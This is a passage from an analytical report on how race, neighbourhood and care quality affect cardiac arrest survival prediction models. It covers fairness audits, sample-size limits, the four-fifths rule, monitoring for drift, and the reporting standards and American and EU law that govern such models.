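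The dispute may affect fewer decisions than it seems to. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, compared predictions with and without race for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. Without race, the predictions were substantially miscalibrated, yet 95% to 98% of people got the same recommendation. In their framework, treatment costs c for everybody and is worth 1 to a person who has or will get the disease. For someone with risk r, the expected gain is:

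r(1 − c) − (1 − r)c = r − c

Doctors should therefore treat when a person's risk, r, is above the threshold c. Most people whose recommendation changes when race is added to the model have a risk close to c, so they gain or lose little from treatment. For heart disease, the race-blind model gave 388 units of benefit per 10,000 people compared with treating nobody, and including race added about 2 more. Similarly, in a study of 21,617 people in Amsterdam, switching to the race-free kidney equation left their estimated heart risk virtually unchanged (*Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification*).

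Coots and colleagues assume that the race-aware predictions are the true risks. That is reasonable for their comparison, but the assumption is disputed in cardiac arrest because recorded survival partly reflects the care patients received.

Any choice of model implies a view of what causes the gap. In lung function testing, newer equations average across races instead of expecting lower values from Black patients. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* calculates that this amounts to assuming social conditions cause 62% of the gap between Black and White people. The race-blind cardiac arrest model implies a similar figure, since 12.7% is 55% of the way from 11% to 14%. Nobody chose that 55%, which is just the share of CPR recipients who were White.

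### Neighbourhood as a predictor

The PREVENT cardiovascular risk equations include an optional deprivation index based on the patient's ZIP code (*Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility*). Using such an index avoids asking about race but can have the same effect as including it. A deprived address normally raises the predicted risk of heart disease, which makes treatment more likely. In a cardiac arrest model, it would lower predicted survival and could make treatment less likely.

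The cocaine and methamphetamine study rejects ZIP codes because an area's average can be wrong for an individual patient. Suppose two patients both received compressions after three minutes, but one collapsed in a district where the average delay is eight. A model given the district but not the actual delay would give that patient a worse prognosis. Recording each patient's delay would remove this error.

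Harford's community variables made predictions in Chicago more accurate, which is useful to a city deciding where to teach CPR. At the bedside, the same variables would give some patients a worse prognosis because of where they collapsed. Direct measurements, such as the minutes to the first compression or whether the patient has kidney disease, are better there because they describe the patient and doctors can check them.

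### Telling families and clinicians what to expect

A family deciding whether to continue life support needs to know what will probably happen if treatment continues at the patient's current hospital. The estimate should therefore reflect the care that hospital actually gives and any harm that poor care has already done, because an estimate based on ideal care would be misleading.

Race adds little to such a conversation. In the example, 42 of the 385 Black or Hispanic patients who received CPR survived. With numbers that small, the true survival rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 14%, a range that includes the estimate made without race. The family can learn far more about their relative from brain scans and examinations. Recorded race is also unreliable for some groups, and an unconscious patient can't correct it.

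Calibration matters more here than ranking. In *Development and validation of multivariable risk adjustment models*, Boulton, Ji and colleagues (2025) built a survival model from cardiac arrests in England in 2016 and tested it on 20,143 from 2017. Its AUROC was 0.871, but it overestimated survival among patients with the highest predicted chances, so families given those predictions would have been too hopeful. Training on deaths that followed the withdrawal of treatment makes a model underestimate survival.

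### Allocating scarce treatment

When a hospital has too few places for a treatment, the right choice of patients depends on who would gain most from it. Doctors often want to choose the patients with the best chance of survival, who can be a different group. Suppose there are 430 places for the 859 patients who received CPR. If doctors rank patients by the race-aware prediction, all 430 places go to White patients. The race-blind model doesn't distinguish between the patients, so a lottery would give about 237 places to White patients and 193 to Black or Hispanic patients.

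| What the treatment does | Lives saved, ranking by race-aware prediction | Lives saved, race-blind lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 5 points to everyone's chance | 22 | 22 |
| Raises everyone's chance by two-fifths | 24 | 22 |
| Replaces poor hospital care, raising 11% to 14% | 0 | 6 |

Ranking patients by accurate survival predictions saves about two extra lives if the benefit of treatment grows with the patient's chance of survival, and none if the benefit is the same for everyone. If the scarce resource is a bed in a better hospital, that ranking gives every bed to patients who don't need the better care. Giving the beds to Black or Hispanic patients first would save about 12 extra lives. A hospital can't tell from survival records alone which of these cases applies. It needs evidence on how much the treatment helps patients with different prospects, preferably from a randomised trial.

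Race also has more influence when resources are scarce, because the cut-off then depends on capacity and may be far from the point where a treatment's benefits and drawbacks balance. Coots and colleagues found that race-aware predictions gained at most 17 units per 10,000 people in any racial group under ordinary cut-offs. If only the quarter of people with the highest heart risk could get statins, Black people would gain about 80 units per 10,000. Including race would direct statins towards the group at higher risk because the prediction measures need. When doctors use predicted survival to allocate a scarce treatment after cardiac arrest, including race would instead direct it away from the group with worse outcomes.

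### Comparing ambulance agencies and hospitals

When analysts divide a provider's actual number of survivors by the number a model predicted, they don't hold the provider responsible for differences in the variables the model includes. Boulton and colleagues therefore left out response time and the identity of the ambulance service, which they regard as part of the system's performance. They kept age, cause, witnesses, bystander CPR and first rhythm, and did not consider ethnicity or deprivation. Uzendu and colleagues also left out race, following the usual practice for other heart conditions, while Abbott and colleagues included it.

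Suppose one agency treats all the White patients in the example and another treats all the Black or Hispanic patients.

| The model adjusts for | Actual ÷ expected survivors, agency with White patients | Actual ÷ expected survivors, agency with Black or Hispanic patients |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 103 ÷ 94 = 1.09 | 85 ÷ 94 = 0.91 |
| Bystander CPR | 103 ÷ 97 = 1.07 | 85 ÷ 92 = 0.93 |
| Bystander CPR and race | 103 ÷ 103 = 1.00 | 85 ÷ 85 = 1.00 |

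Adjusting for race hides the poorer care completely. But if unrecorded kidney disease had caused the extra deaths, a ratio of 0.93 would make an agency look worse when its care was just as good. Real agencies treat several groups, so analysts can estimate the race term from differences within agencies. An agency that gives all its patients poor care would then still have fewer survivors than expected. If an agency gives poor care only to its Black patients, the adjustment would hide part of the shortfall, because the model would predict lower survival for them.

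Adjusting for rhythm can hide the harm done by a slow response. In the English model, the odds of survival in asystole are 0.04 times those in a shockable rhythm, so a patient with a 29% chance of survival in a shockable rhythm would have a chance under 2% in asystole. If a slow service finds ten such patients in asystole who would have been in a shockable rhythm earlier, it loses about three lives, but its score barely changes because its expected number of survivors also falls by almost three. Adjusting for bystander CPR can similarly hide poor coaching of callers where the agency's own dispatchers are responsible for it.

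How expected survivors are calculated can distort the comparison. Abbott and colleagues counted every patient with a predicted chance of survival above 17% as an expected survivor. A region with 100 patients at 20% would therefore have 100 expected survivors, while one with 100 patients at 15% would have none. Adding up the probabilities instead would give 20 and 15 expected survivors. Because their model includes race, a small difference in predicted survival between Black and White patients could also decide whether a patient counted as an expected survivor.

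Hospitals have had the same argument about patients' income and housing. *Adjustment for Social Risk Factors in a Measure of Clinician Quality* describes two opposing proposals from 2021. David Nerenz and colleagues wanted quality measures to be adjusted for social risk by default when the evidence for and against adjustment is equally valid, to be fair to clinicians. Jaffery and Safran argued that outcome measures should never be adjusted for social risk, because this can perpetuate disparities, and that payments should be adjusted instead.

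*Teaching and Safety-Net Hospital Penalization in the Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program* found that safety-net hospitals, which treat many poor patients, were 41% more likely to be penalised under a federal programme on hospital-acquired complications. The researchers suspect the cause is that the programme does not adjust for socioeconomic factors, though worse care at underfunded hospitals would produce the same result. Medicare's new equity adjustment will move many hospitals into different performance categories and redirect money to those with more minority and low-income patients, according to *Effect of disability, homelessness, and neighborhood marginalization on risk adjustment*.

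For ambulance agencies, it seems better to keep funding decisions separate from performance measurement. An agency in a poor area may need more funding, but a lower survival target would hide the reason. Another option is to compare patients within the same provider. A Massachusetts insurer uses this kind of comparison to set payments for narrowing racial gaps, so adjusting for social risk would make little or no difference to the payments (*Launching Financial Incentives for Physician Groups to Improve Equity of Care*).

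Few ambulance agencies have enough patients to compare survival this way. Half of those that Uzendu and colleagues studied had 125 or fewer arrests over a study period of up to five years, which means about a dozen survivors at most. Small agencies could instead compare steps of care, such as the time to the first compression, because every eligible call provides a measurement.

### Predicting survival under a stated standard of care

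For a decision about treatment, developers could estimate a patient's chance of surviving with care of a stated standard. In the equation that splits recorded survival into patients with and without CPR, this means using s₁(x), survival with CPR, for everyone. In the example with poorer care after CPR, the standard could be the care White patients received. The prediction for everyone who received CPR would then be 14%, and all 859 would qualify for the treatment.

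This works only if the records contain everything that influenced both the care and the outcome. If unrecorded illness caused the gap, 14% would be too high for Black or Hispanic patients, and some would undergo a burdensome treatment with less chance of success. The records must also include patients of every kind who received the standard care. In Texas, few patients from Black neighbourhoods reached the better hospitals, so a model would have to extrapolate from patients who lived elsewhere. The registry must also show whether the care met the standard, which a yes-or-no entry for CPR doesn't do.

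Developers have to define the standard precisely, because a patient's risk depends on the treatment strategy. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) distinguishes the risk if a patient is never treated from the risk if treatment practice stays the same. Existing methods differ in which of the two they estimate. To test a prediction of untreated risk, researchers first estimate when treated patients would have had the event without treatment, so the test depends on an assumed treatment effect as well as the recorded outcomes.

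### Changing the label, the training or the data

A label recorded earlier in the chain of care is affected by less of that care. Hospital care and decisions to withdraw treatment can't change whether the heart restarted before the patient arrived, so ROSC suits a model that guides crews at the scene. It still reflects bystander CPR and ambulance delays. It is also harder to predict than survival. With almost the same predictors, the English team's AUROC was 0.712 for a pulse at hospital handover and 0.871 for survival. The two outcomes also differ in how often they occur, since 28.6% of the team's patients had a pulse at handover but only 8.2% survived, so a prediction of ROSC is not a prediction of survival.

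Developers could instead treat deaths after withdrawal of life support as unknown outcomes. That assumes these patients would have done as well as patients with similar records whose treatment continued. Doctors usually withdraw treatment for reasons that registries don't record, so the predictions would probably be too optimistic.

Group recalibration keeps the model but corrects its probabilities separately for each group:

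log odds (new) = a + b × log odds (old)

Changing a moves all of a group's predictions up or down, and changing b spreads them out or pulls them together. Both can matter. In the diabetes study, predictions for minority groups were too extreme even when the model included ethnicity. Recalibration assumes that a group's past outcomes are a good guide to its future ones, and it needs enough survivors in each group to estimate a and b.

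Reweighting makes patients from a small group count for more in training. This helps when a model fits them badly because there are few of them, but it can't correct their outcomes. In the example, tripling the weight of Black or Hispanic patients lowers the race-blind prediction after CPR from 12.7% to 11.9%, below the cut-off, so nobody gets the treatment. Licoppe and colleagues similarly repeated records until every racial group was the same size. Adding race still lowered the predicted chance of admission by 3.0 points for Hispanic patients and 1.5 points for Black patients.

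Fairness-constrained training penalises a model for differences between groups. Pfohl, Coulet and colleagues (2019), in *Creating Fair Models of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease*, trained one neural network to predict heart attacks and strokes and another to guess each patient's race from the prediction and the actual outcome. The first network was penalised when the second guessed well:

minimise: prediction error − λ × race-guessing error

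A larger λ puts more weight on fairness. The relative spread of false negative rates across racial groups fell from 0.27 to 0.04, but the spread of false positive rates rose from 0.45 to 0.56. The AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.742 overall and from 0.785 to 0.740 for Black patients. The drop for Black patients is uncertain because the test set probably contained only about 25 Black patients who had a heart attack or stroke.

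The loss in performance can be smaller. *Developing A Fair Individualized Polysocial Risk Score (iPsRS)* (2023) tested three fairness methods on a model that predicts hospital admissions in people with type 2 diabetes. The best reduced the AUROC from 0.72 to 0.71 and left the false negative rate for Black patients at 1.07 times the rate for White patients. *FairFML* applied a fairness method to cardiac arrest, but addressed only sex disparities. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* (Ahmed, 2026) found that reweighting and adversarial training like Pfohl's remain largely untested in surgery.

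These methods measure errors against recorded outcomes, which already reflect unequal care. Better data would address this problem more directly. In a study of children with asthma that Razzano reviewed, 41% of poorer children had missing records, compared with 24% of better-off children, and the model made more errors for the poorest quarter of children.

For cardiac arrest, the most useful variables to add would be the time of the first compression, compression depth where a device can measure it, illnesses before the arrest, and the reason for stopping treatment. These would help separate the effects of care from the effects of illness.

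## Auditing a cardiac arrest model, and what standards and laws require

A subgroup audit measures a model's performance separately for each group of patients. The arithmetic is easy, but deciding which groups to compare and which measures to use is harder. For example, whether the ROSC model that Ning and colleagues checked looked fair depended on the measure, since it looked fair on error rates but unfair on predictive values.

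### The decision and the harm of each error

An auditor first needs to know how people will use the prediction. Ganta, Kia and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Predicting Cancer Mortality Across Racial Subgroups*, audited a model that predicts whether a cancer patient will die within 180 days. The Mount Sinai hospitals in New York planned to have a positive prediction prompt the oncologist to discuss the patient's goals for care. A patient the model missed might never have that discussion, while a false alarm would only lead to an extra one, so the team gave priority to equal sensitivity across racial groups. In an ambulance, a prediction of death could end resuscitation and a false alarm could be fatal, so the same kind of model would need a different audit.

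A crew that stops resuscitation whenever the chance of survival is below a cut-off c treats one lost survivor as being as bad as (1 − c) / c fruitless attempts. That is 99 attempts at a cut-off of 1%, and 9 at a cut-off of 10%. If an agency using the 10% cut-off would accept more than 9 fruitless attempts to avoid losing one survivor, its cut-off is too high for everyone, even if results are equal across groups.

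| Use of the model | Error to worry about most | What to compare between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping resuscitation | Stopping on someone who could live | Share of potential survivors whom the tool would give up on, and survival among everyone it would give up on |
| Recognising an arrest from a call | Missing an arrest | Sensitivity and seconds to the alert, by the caller's language |
| Telling a family what to expect | A wrong probability | Calibration |
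| Allocating a scarce treatment | Passing over someone who would benefit | Estimated gain from treatment, preferably from trials |
| Comparing agencies | Blaming or excusing an agency because of its patients | Actual survivors divided by expected survivors |
| Forecasting arrests | Predicting too few in a neighbourhood | Forecasts against all arrests, including people found too late to treat |

Researchers have names for several such comparisons. Equal opportunity means equal sensitivity, equalised odds means equal sensitivity and equal false positive rates, and predictive parity means equal PPV. Demographic parity means an equal share of positive predictions in every group. It suits few cardiac arrest tools, because groups can differ in how ill they are, and Ning and colleagues left it out of their software's main chart for a similar reason. Comparing these shares is still useful, because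 if a stopping rule selects a quarter more patients in poor neighbourhoods, somebody should find out why.

A stopping rule needs both comparisons in the table, because poor care can by itself keep a group's survival below the 1% limit.

### Choosing the groups

Race, income, sex and age are the obvious groups to compare. A call-recognition tool also needs a comparison by language, and a tool that several agencies share needs one by agency. Patients with no recorded race should stay in the audit as a separate group, because leaving them out changes which patients are compared.

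Separate checks by race and by income can fail to show where a problem lies. In this invented example, a model is meant to identify 500 patients who survived.

| Survivors the model identified | Higher-income areas | Lower-income areas | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 240 of 300 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| Black | 32 of 40 (80%) | 36 of 60 (60%) | 68 of 100 (68%) |
| All | 272 of 340 (80%) | 116 of 160 (73%) | 388 of 500 (78%) |

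An audit by race would show 68% against 80%, and an audit by income 73% against 80%, but neither would show that the whole gap is among Black patients in poorer areas. A team that saw only the racial gap might lower the cut-off for all Black patients, including those in richer areas, who are not affected by the gap. A team that saw only the income gap might lower it for everyone in poorer areas, including White patients, who are not affected either.

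Crossing five racial groups with four income bands makes 20 groups, while the software by Ning and colleagues handles up to seven at once. It is better to choose a few combinations in advance, based on the evidence about care, than to test all 20 and report the worst, because 20 comparisons at the usual 5% significance level would produce about one false finding by chance alone.

### How many patients an audit needs

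Most audits can say little about small groups. The registry data that Ning and colleagues used include 1,521 Hispanic patients, and a 20% test split leaves about 304 of them. The margin of error on a proportion p among n patients is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 304 Hispanic patients and a ROSC rate of 40%, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points either way. But sensitivity depends only on patients who had the outcome. If the model predicts survival instead of ROSC and 10% of these patients survive, the test set has about 30 Hispanic survivors, and a sensitivity of 80% has a margin of about 14 points either way.

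| Hispanic patients tested | Survivors, at 10% survival | Margin on a sensitivity of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 76 (one of four equal income bands) | 8 | 28 points |
| 304 (a 20% test split) | 30 | 14 points |
| 1,521 (the whole cohort) | 152 | 6 points |
| 13,600 (about one year of CARES) | 1,360 | 2 points |

Suppose a model's true sensitivity is 90% for White patients and 80% for Hispanic patients. With about 2,670 White and 304 Hispanic patients in the test set, an audit would find a statistically significant gap only about one time in four. Otherwise, the model's developers could report no significant difference.

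Rare errors are even harder to rule out. If a stopping rule selects 150 Hispanic patients and none survived, the true survival rate among such patients could still be as high as about 2%. The usual shortcut for estimating this upper limit is to divide 3 by the number of patients. To show that the rate is below 1%, an auditor would need at least 300 selected patients with no survivors.

Published audits can include too few patients from some groups to measure a model's performance in those groups reliably. In *Evaluating the Performance and Potential Bias of Predictive Models*, Hourmozdi, Easton and colleagues (2025) compared tools that detect cardiac amyloidosis, a disease in which abnormal protein stiffens the heart. They concluded that the risk of harm from racial bias was low. Their 176 confirmed cases included 59 Black patients and fewer than 10 Hispanic patients, so one more missed case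 would lower the measured sensitivity among Hispanic patients by more than 10 percentage points.

Cross-validation makes better use of the same patients. Developers divide the cohort into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, then repeat until every part has served once as the test. All 1,521 Hispanic patients then contribute to the audit. However, the audit tests five slightly different models, none of which is the one that goes into use.

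### Pooling sites and estimates

Pooling records from several sites is the most direct way to get more patients. It works if the sites define their data alike and the model errs in the same direction at each. If the model predicts 12% survival for Hispanic patients in one city where 8% survive, and 8% in an equally large city where 12% survive, the errors cancel and the model looks perfectly calibrated in the pooled data. An audit of pooled data should therefore also report how much the results vary between sites.

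Partial pooling is a compromise between trusting a small group's own result and ignoring it. Each group's estimate moves part of the way towards the overall figure, and moves further when the group is small:

estimate = w × (group's own result) + (1 − w) × (overall result)

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here σ² is the variance due to chance in the group's result, and τ² is the variance of the true results between groups. Suppose the model identifies 65% of the 30 Hispanic survivors and 80% of survivors overall. With 30 survivors, the standard error is about 7.3 percentage points, so σ² is about 53. If the true sensitivities of the groups have a standard deviation of about 5 points, τ² is 25, w is 25 / (25 + 53), or 0.32, and the estimated sensitivity for Hispanic survivors is 75%. With 300 Hispanic survivors, w would be 0.82 and the estimate would stay close to 65%.

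Partial pooling guards against alarm over a result that chance could have produced, but it also shrinks real gaps. A 15-point shortfall that the data cannot confirm may be reported as 5 points. Four or five racial groups are too few to estimate the between-group variance (τ²) well. Partial pooling is more reliable across hundreds of ambulance agencies, because there are enough of them to estimate how much true results vary. For race, an audit should publish the unpooled result and its interval next to the pooled one.

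### Reporting results at the cut-off in use

For each group, the report should give the numbers of patients and outcomes, the predicted and observed rates, and the sensitivity, false positive rate, PPV and NPV, with a confidence interval for each estimate. It should include a calibration curve as well as a comparison of averages, because a model's predictions can be too high for the sickest patients and too low for the healthiest but still be right on average.

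An audit should report error rates and predictive values at the cut-off that staff will use. Yang and colleagues applied a 50% cut-off to models of hospital readmission, which they describe as a demonstration. Only about 6% of their patients were readmitted within 30 days, so a hospital might well choose a different cut-off, at which the gaps between groups could be larger or smaller.

Patients near the cut-off are the most informative. If an agency stops resuscitation when predicted survival is below 1%, the auditor can take everyone with a prediction between 0.5% and 1.5% and compare survival between groups. Equal survival would mean that the cut-off represents the same chance of survival in each group. This comparison needs records from before crews used the tool, or from a place like Japan where crews don't stop resuscitation in the field. Once crews follow the tool's advice, patients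 just below the cut-off die because resuscitation stops, so their deaths can't show whether the predictions were right.

An audit also has to count the patients for whom the model gives no prediction. The amyloidosis study excluded 1,432 of its 4,800 selected patients because at least one tool gave no usable prediction, often due to a scan that was too short or unclear. A cardiac arrest model might fail in the same way when a call is too noisy for speech recognition or a record has no response time. If such failures are more common in one group, error rates among the remaining patients will make the model look better than it is.

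### Why the four-fifths ratio is a weak test

Many auditors call a model fair if one group's rate is between 0.8 and 1.25 times another's. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace this test to American employment regulation. Under the original rule, a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Regulators with limited resources use the rule to screen employers, and courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance. Developers of fairness software then made it a general measure for any yes-or-no prediction.

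The result depends on whether the auditor counts the patients a rule continues to treat or the patients it gives up on. Suppose a stopping rule ends resuscitation for 4% of the White patients who could survive and 8% of the Black patients who could. The Black-to-White ratio for continued resuscitation is 92 / 96, or 0.96, which passes easily. The ratio for ended resuscitation is 8 / 4, or 2, which clearly fails.

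The ratio also ignores sample size. A model that identifies 80% of survivors in every group would fail about one time in five in a group with eight survivors, because finding five or fewer is enough to fail. A model with a sensitivity of 60% in a very large group and 70% in the comparison group passes with a ratio of 0.86, though it misses 100 more of every 1,000 survivors in the large group.

In a study that Ahmed reviews, researchers used data from 112,077 patients to build four models that predict readmission after bowel cancer surgery. All four models' AUROC, false positive rate and false negative rate differed significantly between racial groups. The four-fifths test flagged only the "Other" category, which made up less than 6% of patients and may have included people whose race was misrecorded.

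In a better test, auditors decide how large a gap would be unacceptable, in lives or minutes, before anyone sees the results. The model passes if the interval for the gap lies wholly below that size and fails if it lies wholly above. If the interval includes that size, the audit is inconclusive, and reporting "no evidence of bias" would be misleading.

### Audits of two other clinical models

The cancer audit by Ganta and colleagues found no gap by the standard the team had set in advance, since every ratio between groups fell between 0.80 and 1.25. The test set had 43,274 patients, of whom 4,798 had died. The AUROC was 0.75 for Black and Asian patients and 0.76 for White patients.

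| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Died | 15% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 72% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 32% | 28% |
| PPV | 28% | 21% |

The ratio of false positive rates between Black and White patients falls outside a stricter range of 0.90 to 1.11. The difference of 4 percentage points amounts to about 280 extra false alarms among the 6,971 Black patients who lived. That is probably acceptable when an alarm only prompts a conversation, though the team notes that repeated false alarms could lead doctors to ignore the tool for some patients. The PPV difference is in the opposite direction from the one in the ROSC model because this model predicts death, which was more common among Black patients.

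Ganta and colleagues did several things that cardiac arrest researchers could copy. They named the decision, weighed the errors, fixed the threshold before looking at the results and then tried a stricter one. But their main measures did not include calibration by race, which matters because they trained the model on equal numbers of living and dead patients. A model trained that way tends to give probabilities that are far too high for a population in which 11% die. Their intervals for the ratios also look too narrow. They give 0.95 to 0.98 for the ratio of sensitivities between White and Black patients. Based on the numbers of deaths, the interval should be closer to 0.93 to 1.02, although this would not change the verdict.

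Yang and colleagues' best model for predicting readmission after intensive care had higher false positive rates for Black patients, older patients and women. When they grouped the same patients by characteristics of the areas where they lived, false positives were also more common among those from areas with low incomes, with more people who had not finished high school, and with more commuters on public transport.

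They argue that the second set of results is more useful because a health system can do something about transport but not about race. That is fair, but the transport data describe whole counties, and a high false positive rate among patients from counties with many bus commuters does not show that missed appointments caused it. The audit also looked at race and income separately, so it doesn't show whether Black patients from richer areas had the same excess of false positives, which would be evidence against income as the explanation.

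### From a gap to a remedy

A gap between groups can come from the model, the data or the care the data describe. Working back along the chain of care helps to tell these causes apart.

| What the auditor finds | Likely source | Where to act |
|---|---|---|
| The gap disappears when a 911 responder witnessed the collapse | Minutes lost before help arrived | Call handling, CPR and first responders |
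| The gap disappears within the same hospital or agency | Differences between providers | Care at the providers with worse results |
| The gap shrinks when the model includes the time of the first compression or earlier illness | A missing predictor | The registry |
| Ranking in a small group improves when more of its patients are in the training data | Too few patients | The training data |
| Software misses more arrests when callers have an accent | Speech recognition | The model, retrained on such calls |
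| Error rates match but predictive values differ | Different base rates | The reasons why survival differs |

Suppose a model predicts 10% survival for Hispanic patients, but only 7% survive. Its predictions are accurate for those who collapsed in front of a 911 responder, so the error must come from the time before help arrives. The agency then finds that its Spanish-speaking callers wait two minutes longer for CPR instructions. The best fix is to connect callers to interpreters faster. Until that happens, doctors who advise families need the accurate 7% figure. A crew that makes a full effort only when predicted survival is at least 8% should not get it, because patients already harmed by the delay would then also get less treatment.

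If nobody can find the source, the agency still has to decide what to do. For a stopping rule, the cautious choice is to withhold the advice wherever the audit can't rule out an unacceptable loss of survivors, and to let crews follow their existing protocol.

### Drift after deployment

Drift is a loss of accuracy over time because the patients, their care or the records have changed since training. A change in how often bystanders give CPR can cause it. In Chicago, the share of callers who began compressions in cases that needed CPR rose from 35% to 48% between 2020 and 2024. If survival were 14% with CPR and 7% without it (invented rates), a model that leaves out CPR and was trained when the share was 35% would predict 9.5% survival on average. Once the share reached 48%, 10.4% of patients would survive.

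If the improvement reached only some neighbourhoods, the model would start to underestimate survival there while staying accurate elsewhere, even if it had passed its audit and its code had not changed. Including CPR as a predictor only partly solves this. The newly helped patients may get later, dispatcher-coached compressions, so the 14% that the model learned from patients helped by trained relatives may not apply to them. Earlier CPR also keeps more hearts in a shockable rhythm, which changes what can be inferred about a patient from that rhythm.

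This kind of drift takes a long time to detect from survival rates. Chicago treats about 140 arrests a month, with perhaps 14 survivors, so chance alone can move the monthly survival rate by about 5 points either way. Measuring the rate to within 0.9 points, the size of the change in this example, would take roughly two and a half years of data. A 13-point rise in the CPR rate would be clear within a few months. Agencies should therefore monitor the predictors as well as the outcomes, separately for each group, and repeat the full audit when a predictor shifts, a protocol changes, or the registry changes a definition such as its racial categories.

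Monitoring also has to separate drift from the model's own effects. An agency can first run the tool silently, recording its advice without showing it. After launch, the agency can keep hiding the advice in a random share of cases, as the Copenhagen trial did with its alerts, so that some outcomes are unaffected by the tool. This may be hard to defend once a tool that recommends more help has proved useful, but if the tool recommends stopping resuscitation, hiding its advice only means that crews carry on as before.

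### Reporting standards

TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for papers that develop or test a clinical prediction model. Researchers who follow it describe known health inequalities between groups in the setting where the model would be used, explain anything they did about fairness, and report performance with confidence intervals for key subgroups. Ning and colleagues point out that it also emphasizes calibration. Only one detailed comparison by race exists for the published cardiac arrest models, and there would be far more if their developers had followed the checklist.

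PROBAST+AI, from 2025, is a tool for judging studies of prediction models. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it, covering the participants and data sources, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. Ahmed explains that "risk of bias" here means flaws in a study's methods, which is different from unfairness to a group. A study with sound methods can still show that a model works badly for Black patients. A review that used the earlier version of the tool rated 90% of 103 studies of machine learning around the time of surgery as having a high or unclear risk of bias.

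Neither document has legal force or sets a limit on the gap between groups. In practice, journals and buyers can enforce them by refusing a model whose developers have not reported its results by group.

### American law

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A rule in the Federal Register (2024) applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". According to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, the term covers triage flowcharts as well as software, provided that the tool supports clinical decisions. It therefore includes a printed stopping rule as well as a neural network. It probably doesn't include a forecast that an agency uses only to plan ambulance cover.

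Hospitals and other covered organisations had until May 2025 to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. These duties would cover almost every cardiac arrest survival model, even one that leaves out race, because almost all of them use age. They would not cover the basic stopping rule or a model based on postcode and response time, because neither uses any of the listed characteristics. The general ban on discrimination still applies to both, but an organisation that doesn't have to check them may not notice a problem.

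In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck out the rule's provisions on gender identity. The court did not void the section on decision support tools, and a notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirmed in June that the remaining provisions are still in force. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* reported in 2025 that changed priorities, a reorganisation and the removal of online guidance had left the government's intentions on enforcement unclear.

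A second change, which may matter more, came in July 2026, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ended disparate-impact liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in programmes with federal funding. Disparate impact means that a practice harms one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. The change took effect at once, without a public comment period, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*. HHS will still weigh statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination.

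The announcement does not settle how the change affects Section 1557, which takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI. A model that learned from unequal care is a typical case of unintended harm, so the change weakens the main federal route for challenging such a model. It may also make some remedies legally riskier. An agency that set a separate cut-off for Black patients would be treating people differently because of their race, and the department says it will continue to pursue that kind of discrimination. Remedies that change the care itself, such as faster interpreting or annual CPR testing at weaker agencies, avoid that problem.

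Since January 2025, federal certification rules for health-record software have required makers of certified systems to show users information about the predictive tools they supply, including how the developer tested them and checked for fairness. In December 2025 the government proposed dropping these disclosures as part of a much wider cut to the rules. Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that the final rule of October 2026 keeps most of the proposal's core aims but scales it back considerably. A hospital that wants results by racial group would do best to require them in the contract. The certification rules were never much help with 911 call software, which is usually separate from health records.

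### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, lists as high-risk any AI system that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, triages emergency patients, or sets priorities for dispatching ambulances, police or firefighters. Copenhagen's call-recognition software closely fits the first description. A survival model for hospital doctors could come under the triage entry or, if it counts as a medical device that needs outside approval, under the Act's rules for regulated products. A stopping rule that a crew applies from memory isn't AI, so the Act doesn't cover it.

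Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, examine their training data for possible biases, keep logs, allow human oversight and monitor the system in use. If a system keeps learning after launch, they must also limit the risk that biased outputs will influence its later inputs. This requirement addresses the self-fulfilling loop, but a provider that retrains its model yearly on registry data might argue that it doesn't apply.

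The Act as passed set the start of these duties for 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, so developers should check the current text of the Act. Under the original text, systems on the market before the start date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030, and most European emergency call centres are public.

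The Act permits providers to process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict safeguards, where they need it to detect and correct bias. Many European registries hold no ethnicity data, however, so audits that rely on them may only be able to compare patients by the deprivation level of their postcode and by the caller's language.
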